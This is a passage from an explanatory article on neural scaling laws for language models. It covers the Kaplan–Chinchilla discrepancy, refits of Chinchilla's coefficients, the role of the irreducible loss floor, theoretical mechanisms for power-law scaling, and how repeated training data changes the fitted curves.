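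### Which forecasts reach print

Developers choose which forecasts to publish, and they have little reason to publish one if their flagship model missed the predicted loss. The tests above therefore probably make forecasts look more accurate than they are, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

Ordinary practice adds a further filter, because a recipe reaches a flagship model only after its forecasts have come true several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ladder of increasingly large models. From time to time, the team bundled many proposed changes, trained the next-largest model, and adopted it as the new baseline if the projected loss held up. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also describes a framework for pretraining decisions built around scaling. Working up a ladder is sensible because each forecast extends only to the next model size, and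 a miss shows up before the expensive run.

When a run misses the curve, developers usually suspect first that something has gone wrong with the run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recommends this reaction, saying that if no scaling law emerges, the likely cause is the model, its implementation or its hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each step adjusts the parameters. That diagnosis is often right, but the habit makes a real failure of the law hard to recognise. A developer who can afford only one run of the largest size cannot check a deviation with new experiments, as Chrystal was able to do with Schuster's deviations from Ohm's law.

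Some published curves also extend far beyond the runs used to test them. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (2026), Vegesna, Baron and colleagues report that their rule for choosing hyperparameters stayed near-optimal at 16 times the fitted compute. They also extrapolate a rule for model size to 10²⁹ FLOP, about 2,600 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, and arrive at about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's ratio would give. The successful test covered a different rule over a much shorter extrapolation, so it provides almost no support for the model-size prediction.

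### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The best-documented failure of extrapolation concerned how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, put the exponent at about 0.5. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the 2020 exponent implies 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text, while the 2022 exponent implies a tenfold increase in both.

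The Chinchilla formula shows where such an exponent comes from. With compute fixed, a model that is 1% larger must train on about 1% less text. The larger size lowers the loss in proportion to a × A/N^a, and the missing text raises it in proportion to b × B/D^b. At the best split the two effects cancel. Setting them equal and substituting D = C/6N gives

best N ∝ C^(b/(a + b))

If the loss exponents for model size and data are equal, parameters and training text should grow in proportion. The 2020 advice was to grow parameters as compute to the power 0.73, which is optimal only if the data exponent is 2.7 times the size exponent. Developers followed this advice, and Lourie and colleagues blame it for a generation of language models, including Gopher, that were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

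Two papers explained the discrepancy in 2024. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of it to how parameters were counted. A language model has an embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of their counts. The omission matters most for small models, and many of theirs were very small. In a network with four layers, a width of 128 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table holds 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network holds 0.8 million. In a network with the dimensions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, the table holds less than 0.4% of the parameters. Between these two networks the full count grows about 24,000-fold, but the count without the table grows about 221,000-fold. Leaving the table out therefore makes the best model size appear to rise too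 steeply with compute. When Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's law at Kaplan's scale, using Kaplan's way of counting, they obtained an exponent close to Kaplan's.

Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the 2020 experiments and found three causes of the disagreement with Chinchilla. The 2020 study had left the network's last layer out of its count of computation. Its warm-up, the opening phase in which training adjusts the parameters only gently, was too long for the smallest models. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, also needed different settings at different scales. With all three corrected, their exponent agreed with Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the schedule by which the adjustments shrink towards the end of training, but Porian and colleagues found that changing it was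 not essential for the exponents to agree.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026) have since reproduced the gap in networks with only two layers by counting parameters with and without the embeddings. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and found that each gave a reasonable scaling law. These results are compatible because the way of counting can have little effect on how well a curve fits the losses and still change the advice a developer draws from it.

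The change to the 2020 advice on model size is better described as the correction of an error than as a refinement. Part of the error came from counting. Kaplan's slope of 0.73 was roughly right for very small models counted in one particular way, but it was taken as general, as Barlow's square-root law for electric current had been. The warm-up and optimiser settings were a plainer mistake, since they left some small models worse than they needed to be. The broad finding of 2020, that loss falls smoothly with scale, survived.

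Kaplan and colleagues had themselves noticed that their trends conflict at large enough scale, where the compute trend implies a lower loss than the data trend allows. They estimated that the two trends cross near a trillion parameters and 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (about 9 × 10²³ FLOP), with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and concluded that the laws must break down before then. Chinchilla's training budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP was within the uncertainty of that estimate.

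### One set of runs, two sets of coefficients

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues corrected Chinchilla's formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the results of about 240 of the original runs from a figure in the 2022 paper, fitted the same equation again, and found that the published coefficients fit those runs poorly. A member of the Chinchilla team later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early.

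| | Published fit (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 406.4/N^0.34 | 482.0/N^0.3478 |
| Data term | 410.7/D^0.28 | 2,085.4/D^0.3658 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with both inputs 100 times as large | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Best model size for Chinchilla's compute | 32 billion | 73 billion |

At Chinchilla's size, the refit predicts a loss of 1.97, the sum of the floor, a size term of 0.082 and a data term of 0.075. The published fit's data term is more than twice as large, but its lower floor offsets most of the difference, so the two predictions are less than 2% apart.

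Increasing both model size and training data a hundredfold takes 10,000 times the compute, about the same factor as in the GPT-4 forecast. In the published fit, the size term then falls to 0.017 and the data term to 0.045, for a total loss of 1.75. In the refit, they fall to 0.016 and 0.014, for a total of 1.85. The gap between the two predictions grows from under 0.04 to almost 0.10. The published fit's prediction is also below the refit's floor of 1.82, so no model can reach it if the refit is right.

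In the last row, the published coefficients imply that the best model for Chinchilla's compute would have 32 billion parameters, not 70 billion, and be trained on about 93 tokens per parameter. The refit implies 73 billion parameters and about 18 tokens per parameter, close to the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built. They had estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways, and the formula was only one of them. Near the best split, the loss barely changes with model size, so a small error in the fitted surface can change the recommended size a lot. By the published formula, moving from 70 to 32 billion parameters at the same compute lowers the loss by only 0.007.

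The confidence intervals published in 2022 were too narrow to show how uncertain the fit was. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the 2022 team had probably made fewer than 500. Rounding the coefficients also matters at this level of precision, since a data exponent of 0.285 instead of 0.28 would lower the predicted loss for Chinchilla by 0.02.

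### What happens when the floor is missing

The refit moved the irreducible loss by 0.13. Some studies have left this term out, which causes larger errors. With unlimited data, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.04 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.85 for one with 10 billion. A fit without the irreducible loss is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line through these two points has a slope of −0.043, so the exponent appears to be 0.043 instead of the formula's 0.34. Extended to a trillion parameters, the line gives a loss of 1.52, while the formula gives 1.72.

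The Pythia test shows the same effect in real models. A power law without a floor, fitted to the five smallest models, underestimated the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50. Adding a floor cut the average error on the held-out models from 22% to the 5.9% in the table. Barkeshli and colleagues find that omitting this floor, the irreducible loss, can easily make a fitted exponent less than half its proper value. In their experiments, the two-variable Chinchilla formula also often fits worse than separate curves for size and for data, and they say it has no strong theoretical basis.

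Uslu and colleagues included a loss floor in their fit, but they could set it anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 with almost no change in the quality of the fit, because a higher floor and a larger data exponent compensate for each other. Their forecasts at up to 113 times the compute were still accurate because the alternative fits give nearly the same predictions over that range.

### How uncertainty grows with distance

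Suppose for a moment that the power law is exactly right and that somebody has revealed the floor E. Taking logarithms of L − E then leaves a straight line in u, the logarithm of compute. If single runs scatter around the line by σ, textbook statistics gives the standard error of the line at u as

σ √(1/n + (u − ū)²/S)

where n is the number of runs, ū is the average of their positions, and S is the sum of their squared distances from ū. Take ten runs spread evenly over a thousandfold range of compute, with a scatter of 2%. At the top of that range the standard error is 1.2%. At 100 times more compute it is 2.4%, and at 10,000 times it is 3.7%. The error grows only with the logarithm of the distance, which helps explain why long extrapolations can work at all. It also applies only to the part of the loss above the floor. Where that part is an eighth of the total, as in Chinchilla, an error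 of 3.7% comes to just under half a percent of the loss.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) draws an uncertainty band for invented data and notes that estimating the floor, the loss at which the curve levels off, adds further uncertainty that is correlated with uncertainty in the slope. Lourie and colleagues show how large this added uncertainty is in real models. They drew several independent samples of 128 runs, each covering models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, and fitted a law to each sample. The curves agree near the data but diverge beyond it because the estimated floors differ greatly. These estimates become reliable only once the losses begin to level off, and by then extrapolation is much less useful.

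Assumptions about the floor can reverse a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two places in a network for the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through it within a manageable range. Putting them before each main block gave better results at every size tested. When the researchers fitted a separate floor for each design, the extrapolated curves crossed, and putting the layers after each block appeared to do better at larger sizes. When they fitted one floor to both designs, the curves did not cross. Both fits used the same experiments and differed only in what they assumed about the floor, which had not been measured. Lourie and colleagues trusted the comparison near the data and chose to put the layers before each block.

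### How small can the runs be?

Fitting a scaling law takes the least compute with tiny models, but results from tiny models are often distrusted. Lourie and colleagues cite a survey that found scaling laws unreliable when they were based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a company's account of its own research, reports that many changes that improve tiny models don't help big ones.

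Lourie and colleagues argue that the tiny models were badly tuned. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million, trying random combinations of hyperparameters at each size and keeping the best. With 4 combinations per size they saw no scaling law, and with 16 it was too noisy to estimate. With 64 a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models need so many trials because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

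The search takes relatively little compute. If text grows in step with size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. The finding may also explain some earlier failures, including part of Kaplan's. Poorly tuned small models have a higher loss than they should, which makes the curve look too steep, so a law fitted to them tends to predict too low a loss for larger models. But the test covered only a factor of eight in size, and Lourie and colleagues warn against comparing designs by pure extrapolation much beyond that range.

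### Curves with bends, and predictors that learn

All of this assumes that one power law holds throughout. Caballero and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), offered a formula for cases where it does not. With a single bend, or break, it reads

L = E + k x^(−p) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−qf)

Here x is the resource, such as compute, and k is a constant. The part above the floor falls with exponent p when x is well below the break at d, and with exponent p + q when x is well above it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three constants, so the formula can fit curves that a plain power law cannot, including ones that rise before they fall.

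Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a sharp enough break cannot be predicted from the points before it. Suppose the exponent drops from 0.34 to 0.14 at a break point d, and a researcher has data only up to a tenth of d. If the break is gradual, with a width parameter f of 1, the loss above the floor at the edge of the data is already 1.9% higher than a plain power law gives, which careful runs might detect. If the break is sharp, with f = 0.1, the difference is two parts in a trillion. Hooke's law similarly fails gradually for rubber and abruptly for mild steel.

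Another approach replaces formulas with a neural network that learns how training curves tend to continue. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 144 finished runs, then used it to predict the rest of a new run from the first fifth. The network forecasts scores on 66 tasks, not loss. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. Broken scaling laws did no better than that curve on six of the ten benchmarks the paper reports separately, even though both methods received the true future loss as an input. The errors of both methods were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

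The network's error bars may be more useful than its point predictions. Ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time. *Predictable Scaling* (Zhong, 2026) also reports calibrated uncertainty, for recommendation models, and says that comparing designs took 79% to 88% less compute. But a range is calibrated only for runs like those used to check it, and both studies extrapolate a fairly short way beyond their data.

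In an example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, forecast the final loss of a training run from its settings and the first fifth of the run. Claude extended the curve as an approximate power law and listed its assumptions, including "No divergence, restarts, or mixture change in the remaining run."

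## Does any theory say where the curves should stop holding?

The points on a fitted curve do not show where it stops holding, so anyone who extrapolates it has to assume that it continues. Knowing the mechanism behind the curve can reduce the guesswork. In Drude's model of Ohm's law, for example, a ratio of speeds rises before the law fails. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several mechanisms for neural scaling laws, and most of them explain why the power law holds and also imply that it will stop holding at some point.

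### Cutting the data into smaller pieces

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats learning as approximating a smooth function. Suppose the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and a model divides it into small cubes of side s and fits the function separately in each.

1. There are 1/s^d small cubes. If each takes a fixed number of parameters, s is proportional to N^(−1/d).
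2. In each small cube the model uses a flat approximation, like a tangent to a curve. A smooth function departs from its tangent as the square of the distance, so the error is proportional to s².
3. The loss is the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴. Cross-entropy behaves the same way, because its excess over the irreducible loss starts with the square of the error in the probabilities.
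4. Putting these together, the excess loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

In two dimensions the exponent is 2, so a model ten times as large has a hundredth of the excess loss. In 12 dimensions the exponent is a third, so the same increase in size only halves the excess loss.

Sharma and Kaplan assume that a network maps its inputs onto a data manifold, a surface that has far fewer dimensions than raw text and keeps only what matters for the prediction. They estimate the manifold's dimension, d, from the distances between neighbouring points in the network's internal activity, so they can check the scaling exponent against a separate measurement.

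The check worked well on artificial problems. They trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and 4 divided by the fitted exponent came out close to the measured d. When a teacher added separate functions of three and six inputs, the exponent corresponded to six inputs rather than nine, as the theory predicts.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. They regard 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, which can be higher if the function has special structure, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't support it much. The 0.076 also comes from a fit without a floor, while the theory describes loss above the floor. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 would imply a d of about 12.

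The theory does explain why the power law holds over such a wide range of model sizes. Halving s takes 2^d times as many parameters, so a tenfold range of s corresponds to a 10^d-fold range of model sizes, or a trillionfold range when d is 12. To test this, Sharma and Kaplan used an arbitrary loss of 0.006 as a stand-in for the floor and asked how large a student had to be to reach it. For the simplest teachers, they found that size by extrapolating the power law, which assumes much of what a test of the law's limit should check.

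They also suggest that the exponent could fall as models grow. A data manifold might be shaped like a pancake, with two wide dimensions and a thin third one. Models too small to resolve the thickness would in effect fit a two-dimensional manifold, with an exponent of 2. Larger models would fit a three-dimensional one, and the exponent would fall to 4/3. The smaller models' results would give no sign of this change.

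### Which resource is scarce

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data and distinguished two kinds of scaling.

In resolution-limited scaling, one resource is scarce and the other is effectively unlimited. If data is scarce, the distance from a new input to the nearest of the D training examples shrinks as D^(−1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The loss then falls as D^(−n/d), where n is at least 2 and typically 4 or more, so the exponent depends on the data.

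Variance-limited scaling describes how loss changes with a resource that is already plentiful. If a model's size is fixed and the amount of data, D, keeps growing, the loss approaches a plateau set by that size. If the approach is smooth, the loss can be expanded in powers of 1/D, and the first correction to the plateau is proportional to 1/D, much as Hooke's law is the first surviving term of its expansion. The exponent is therefore 1 whatever the data or architecture. When the network is wide and data is limited, the exponent for width (the number of units in a layer) is also 1. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that the two kinds of scaling coexist, since one resource is the bottleneck while the others are not.

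Bahri and colleagues tested standard image datasets and architectures and found exponents near 1 in the cases where they expected them. The link between exponent and dimension was clear for student and teacher networks but less so for the image datasets. Changing the input images strongly altered the exponent, but merging the categories the network had to tell apart did not.

The limit here is the point where the bottleneck switches between data and model size. Developers can calculate it from a fitted law and avoid it by increasing both together. Beyond that point, the theory and the Chinchilla formula give different exponents for data. The Chinchilla exponent stays at about 0.3 however small the model is, but Bahri and colleagues argue that it should rise to 1 once model size is the bottleneck. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that Kaplan and colleagues designed their 2020 formula to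 have this 1/D behaviour. The difference matters most for small models trained on very large amounts of text.

The theory is easy to apply backwards. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports fitted exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, and infers that model size is in the variance-limited regime and that chemical data has a dimension of at least about 7.4. This interprets the fit but doesn't test the theory, which would require measuring the dimension separately.

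### Skills learned in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that prediction requires many separate skills and facts, called quanta. It also assumes that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used quanta first, and that how often quanta are used follows a power law.

For a small example, suppose that every token needs exactly one skill, and that the loss on it is 1 if the model lacks the skill and 0 if it has it. Let skill number k be the one needed for a share 0.608/k² of all tokens, where 0.608 makes the shares add up to 1. The first skill covers 61% of tokens, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. The loss of a model with the first n skills is the combined share of all the skills it lacks:

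| Skills learned | Loss if the list is endless | Loss if the list stops at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3921 | 0.3915 |
| 10 | 0.0579 | 0.0572 |
| 100 | 0.00605 | 0.00544 |
| 500 | 0.00121 | 0.00061 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0 |

If the list of skills is endless, then from 10 skills onwards, learning ten times as many cuts the loss to about a tenth. When the model learns skill 101, its loss on the tokens that need that skill drops abruptly from 1 to 0, but its average loss falls by only 1%, so the average curve looks smooth. In general, if the share of tokens that need the kth skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), the loss after learning n skills is proportional to n^(−α).

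In the last column, the first 1,000 skills have the same shares and the few remaining tokens need no skill. The two columns differ by 0.0006 in every row. This difference is 1% of the loss at 10 skills, 10% at 100 and all of it at 1,000. A researcher who had trained models only up to 10 skills would need very precise measurements to tell the two cases apart.

If each skill takes the same number of parameters, the size exponent is α. If a model also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, rarer skills need more text. The number of skills learned, n, then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the data exponent is α/(α+1), which is smaller than the size exponent. The published Chinchilla fit agrees fairly well. Its size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the fitted value is 0.28. But the 2024 refit has a data exponent of 0.366, slightly larger than its size exponent of 0.348.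 Michaud and colleagues, writing before the refit, judged the published exponents too messy to show whether the predicted relation holds.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested its proposed mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. The network learned each subtask suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly. The predicted and measured exponents matched only roughly. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was 0.45.

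"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" grouped 10,000 tokens of real language according to which parameters of a small Pythia model would change to improve their prediction, and treated each group as a skill. Group size fell with rank with a slope of −1.24, while the loss curve implied −1.08. The paper put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and on the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. Adding a floor to the fit nearly doubles the exponent and would make the implied slope about −1.16. That is also within the uncertainty, so the test cannot distinguish the two fits.

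Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which they can explain only by supposing that those tokens draw on many skills.

### When the structure runs out

A list of skills that stops at 1,000 is a simple case of data with finite structure. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out a richer one. An artificial source generates data from M hidden features, whose strengths fall as a power law. The model sees N random combinations of those features and fits a linear formula to T training examples. With the best choice of regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting, its loss is close to

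L₀[(1/N + 1/T)^α − (1/M)^α]

While N and T are far below M, the last term is negligible and the loss follows the usual scaling curves, falling as a power law in the scarcer resource and leveling off in the other. Once both pass M, the loss is zero if the training answers contain no noise. If they contain random noise, the loss falls as 1/T beyond that point, whatever the earlier exponent was. When the earlier exponent is below 1, as it is for language models, the loss falls faster after the break.

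Someone who knew the true floor could see signs of the limit well before T reached M. With unlimited model size and an exponent of 0.34, the loss above the floor is already 10% below a pure power law when T is a thousandth of M. But the M term is a constant, like the 0.0006 in the table, so a fit that has to estimate the floor will include this term in its estimate and put the floor too low. The fitted curve would then match every run up to M but keep falling after the real loss had stopped.

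Maloney and colleagues inferred from the success of existing fits that language models had not yet reached M, and suggested measuring it. Their inference gives a lower bound on M, just as a steel bar that has not yet yielded gives a lower bound on its yield stress. The dimension d cannot be used to estimate M, because in their simulations it depended on the exponent and not on M. Their model is also linear and, unlike real networks, cannot learn new features. Zhao and Ren reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the error from unseen features eventually falls exponentially if the number of features is finite.

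### Power laws without power laws in the data

In the accounts of Michaud and Maloney, the curve's power law comes from a power law in the data, but work from 2025 and 2026 shows that it can have other sources.

A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, as directions in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress up to 10,240 features into m numbers and then reconstruct them. They varied how often the features occurred and used weight decay, a training setting, to control how much the features overlapped.

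With little overlap, the network kept the most common features and dropped the rest, and the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. With strong overlap, the loss was close to proportional to 1/m whether the frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or in a straight line. This is because two random directions interfere with an average strength of 1/m, since the squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular axes add up to 1. However, frequencies that fell very steeply gave a larger exponent. Four families of open language models showed strong overlap, and their loss fell as width increased, with an exponent near 1.

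*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (Liu) adds a second part of the loss, which the network's layers reduce by averaging out errors. If that part falls as 1/depth, the best design increases width and depth in proportion. The parameter count N, which grows as width squared times depth, then grows as width cubed, and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that such exponents are fixed and that data and architecture change only the coefficients. The exponent 1/3 is close to Chinchilla's 0.34, but that number had been public for three years when the superposition paper appeared.

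This theory also implies that the 1/m rule should stop holding as the model's width, m, approaches the number of features, ν. Among ν unit vectors in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least (ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)). This bound is about 1/m when ν is much larger than m, and falls to zero when they are equal. If the features were just 50,000 tokens, the bound for a model of width 5,000 would already be 10% below 1/m. If the features are concepts, nobody knows how many there are, so the width at which the rule should fail is unknown.

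Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer networks to predict the next node in random walks on a graph of about 8,000 nodes joined by random links. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss followed one in both model size and amount of data. They then moved towards language in steps, first with text from a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before, and then with text from small language models trained on web text.

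| Training sequences | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on a graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from a bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text, different network settings | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The size exponent fell by half as the text became more like language, which is difficult to reconcile with fixed exponents. The data exponent changed little after the first step. The size exponent of 0.35 in the last row partly reflects how the network was set up, because web text had an exponent of about 0.5 with the settings used for the other rows. Barkeshli and colleagues also doubt that the manifold theory applies here, since sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

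### An exponent calculated from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated a data exponent from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). In a training text of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P, so a model can learn to use context only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). The second property is how much extra context helps. The remaining uncertainty about the next token approaches its floor as n^(−γ). Combining the two gives

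excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The formula has no adjustable constants, and it matched the slopes for two kinds of network on TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. However, Cagnetta and colleagues could not count every long context directly, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models. They therefore predicted how loss falls with more text from how it falls with more context.

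The formula covers only models with ample size and compute. It also assumes that a network quickly masters the context within its reach, an assumption expected to fail for shallow networks. The formula implies a limit that can be calculated in advance. Once the usable distance reaches the longest context the model accepts, more text stops helping in this way. A developer can move that limit by lengthening the context. It is a separate empirical question whether the correlations in text keep fading as the same power law over much longer distances. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling from related statistics of language but leaves open why the uncertainty in text follows a power law.

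### Predictions made before the fit

Cagnetta and colleagues come closest to predicting an exponent for real language in advance, for two small collections of text. Bahri and colleagues' exponent of 1 and Sharma and Kaplan's 4/d also passed tests, though 4/d did so mainly on artificial problems. The skill frequencies in language and the exponent of one third were instead matched to curves that researchers already had. Such matches are weak evidence for a mechanism, because random walks, overlapping vectors and lists of skills all produce power laws, and these stop holding at different points.

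None of these theories can yet be used to predict where the curves will stop holding for a frontier run. The limit would depend on the manifold's hidden thickness, the number of skills, M or the number of concepts, depending on the theory, and nobody has measured any of these for the text that frontier models train on. Kaplan and colleagues estimated a breakdown point in 2020, but they based it on two conflicting fits, not on any of these mechanisms.

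The theories differ on whether loss will fall more slowly or faster than the fitted curve predicts. It will fall more slowly if larger models begin to resolve dimensions in which the data varies only slightly, like the thickness of a pancake. If the models instead learn every feature on a finite list, the loss above the true floor will fall faster, but a developer who had fitted the floor too low would see progress stop earlier than expected.

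## What happens to the curve when data or training methods change?

All of these theories assume that the same kind of network learns from more of the same kind of text. Developers rarely scale up that way. They often change the text, the amount of text per parameter, the precision of the arithmetic or the network itself between a small run and one a thousand times larger. Some changes only shift the fitted curve, much as a longer wire has a different resistance but still obeys Ohm's law. Others require adding a term to the formula, as van der Waals did for dense gases. Changes that alter the exponent are the hardest to handle, because their effect grows with scale and may barely show in small runs.

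### When fresh text runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model is trained on each token only once. This is becoming hard to do. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. A developer who runs short of text can train the model on the same text several times.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to measure what rereading is worth. The first few passes cost little. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Further passes help less and less. To describe this, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

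D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant, about 15.4. While R is small, D′ is close to the total number of tokens read. As R grows, D′ levels off at U(1 + R*), so no amount of repetition can be worth more than having about 16 times as much unique text.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model of Chinchilla's size, 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens but has only 140 billion. The model must read them ten times, so R is 9 and D′/U is 1 + 15.4 × (1 − 0.557), or 7.8. Ten passes are worth as much as 1.09 trillion fresh tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also discount parameters when a model is large for its supply of text, using a formula of the same form with a constant of 5.3. That makes the 70 billion parameters count as 38 billion. Their coefficients for web text are a floor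 of 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and 0.3527 for both exponents, which gives:

| Training text | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion different tokens | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.02 |
| 140 billion tokens, ten passes | 0.097 | 0.085 | 2.05 |
| 140 billion tokens, one pass | 0.097 | 0.174 | 2.14 |

Rereading thus recovers more than three quarters of what the missing text would have contributed.

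The loss this formula predicts can level off but never rise, whereas real losses do rise. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this, but they expected better settings to prevent it and left most of the runs that got worse out of the fit. Kim and colleagues found the rise again with 200 million tokens of web text. Too many passes over the data made a model worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even when each had its best number of passes. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same rise.

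Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a term. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to single-pass runs, used it to predict longer runs as if every repeat were fresh text, and modelled the shortfall. Their simplest version is

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P R N/U

With no repeats, the last term vanishes and the old formula returns. With repeats, it measures overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training text that don't help with other text. Larger models overfit faster, so the term grows with N. To test the advice that follows from each law, they trained the model it recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP:

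| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, version with four new constants | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The 2023 paper had advised spending extra compute on more passes rather than on a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues trace this advice to the paper's base coefficients, which came from the Chinchilla team's runs and fitted the paper's own single-pass runs poorly. When the coefficients are fitted to those single-pass runs instead, the constant that controls the discount on parameters rises from 5.3 to 3,294, which almost eliminates the discount. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the original discount accounts for 0.019 of the predicted 0.026 increase in loss from ten passes, so most of that increase depended on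 the Chinchilla coefficients.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the new term on models of up to about a billion parameters and 16 passes, and say they cannot confirm that their exponents hold at frontier scale. Yan (2026), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, finds that the number of passes for which repeated data works nearly as well as new data depends on the dataset's size and distribution, so four passes is not a safe limit for every dataset. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* reports that when only part of a corpus is repeated, the damage is greatest at an intermediate number of repeats.

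The upturn also depends on the training method. Weight decay discourages overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero. When Kim and colleagues made it about 30 times stronger than usual for their largest models, the upturn disappeared. The loss then followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent is three times Chinchilla's, so this is a different curve rather than the old one with a correction. Kim and colleagues also lowered the estimated limit from 3.43 to 3.27 by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, so the text alone did not set the limit.

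### Better text

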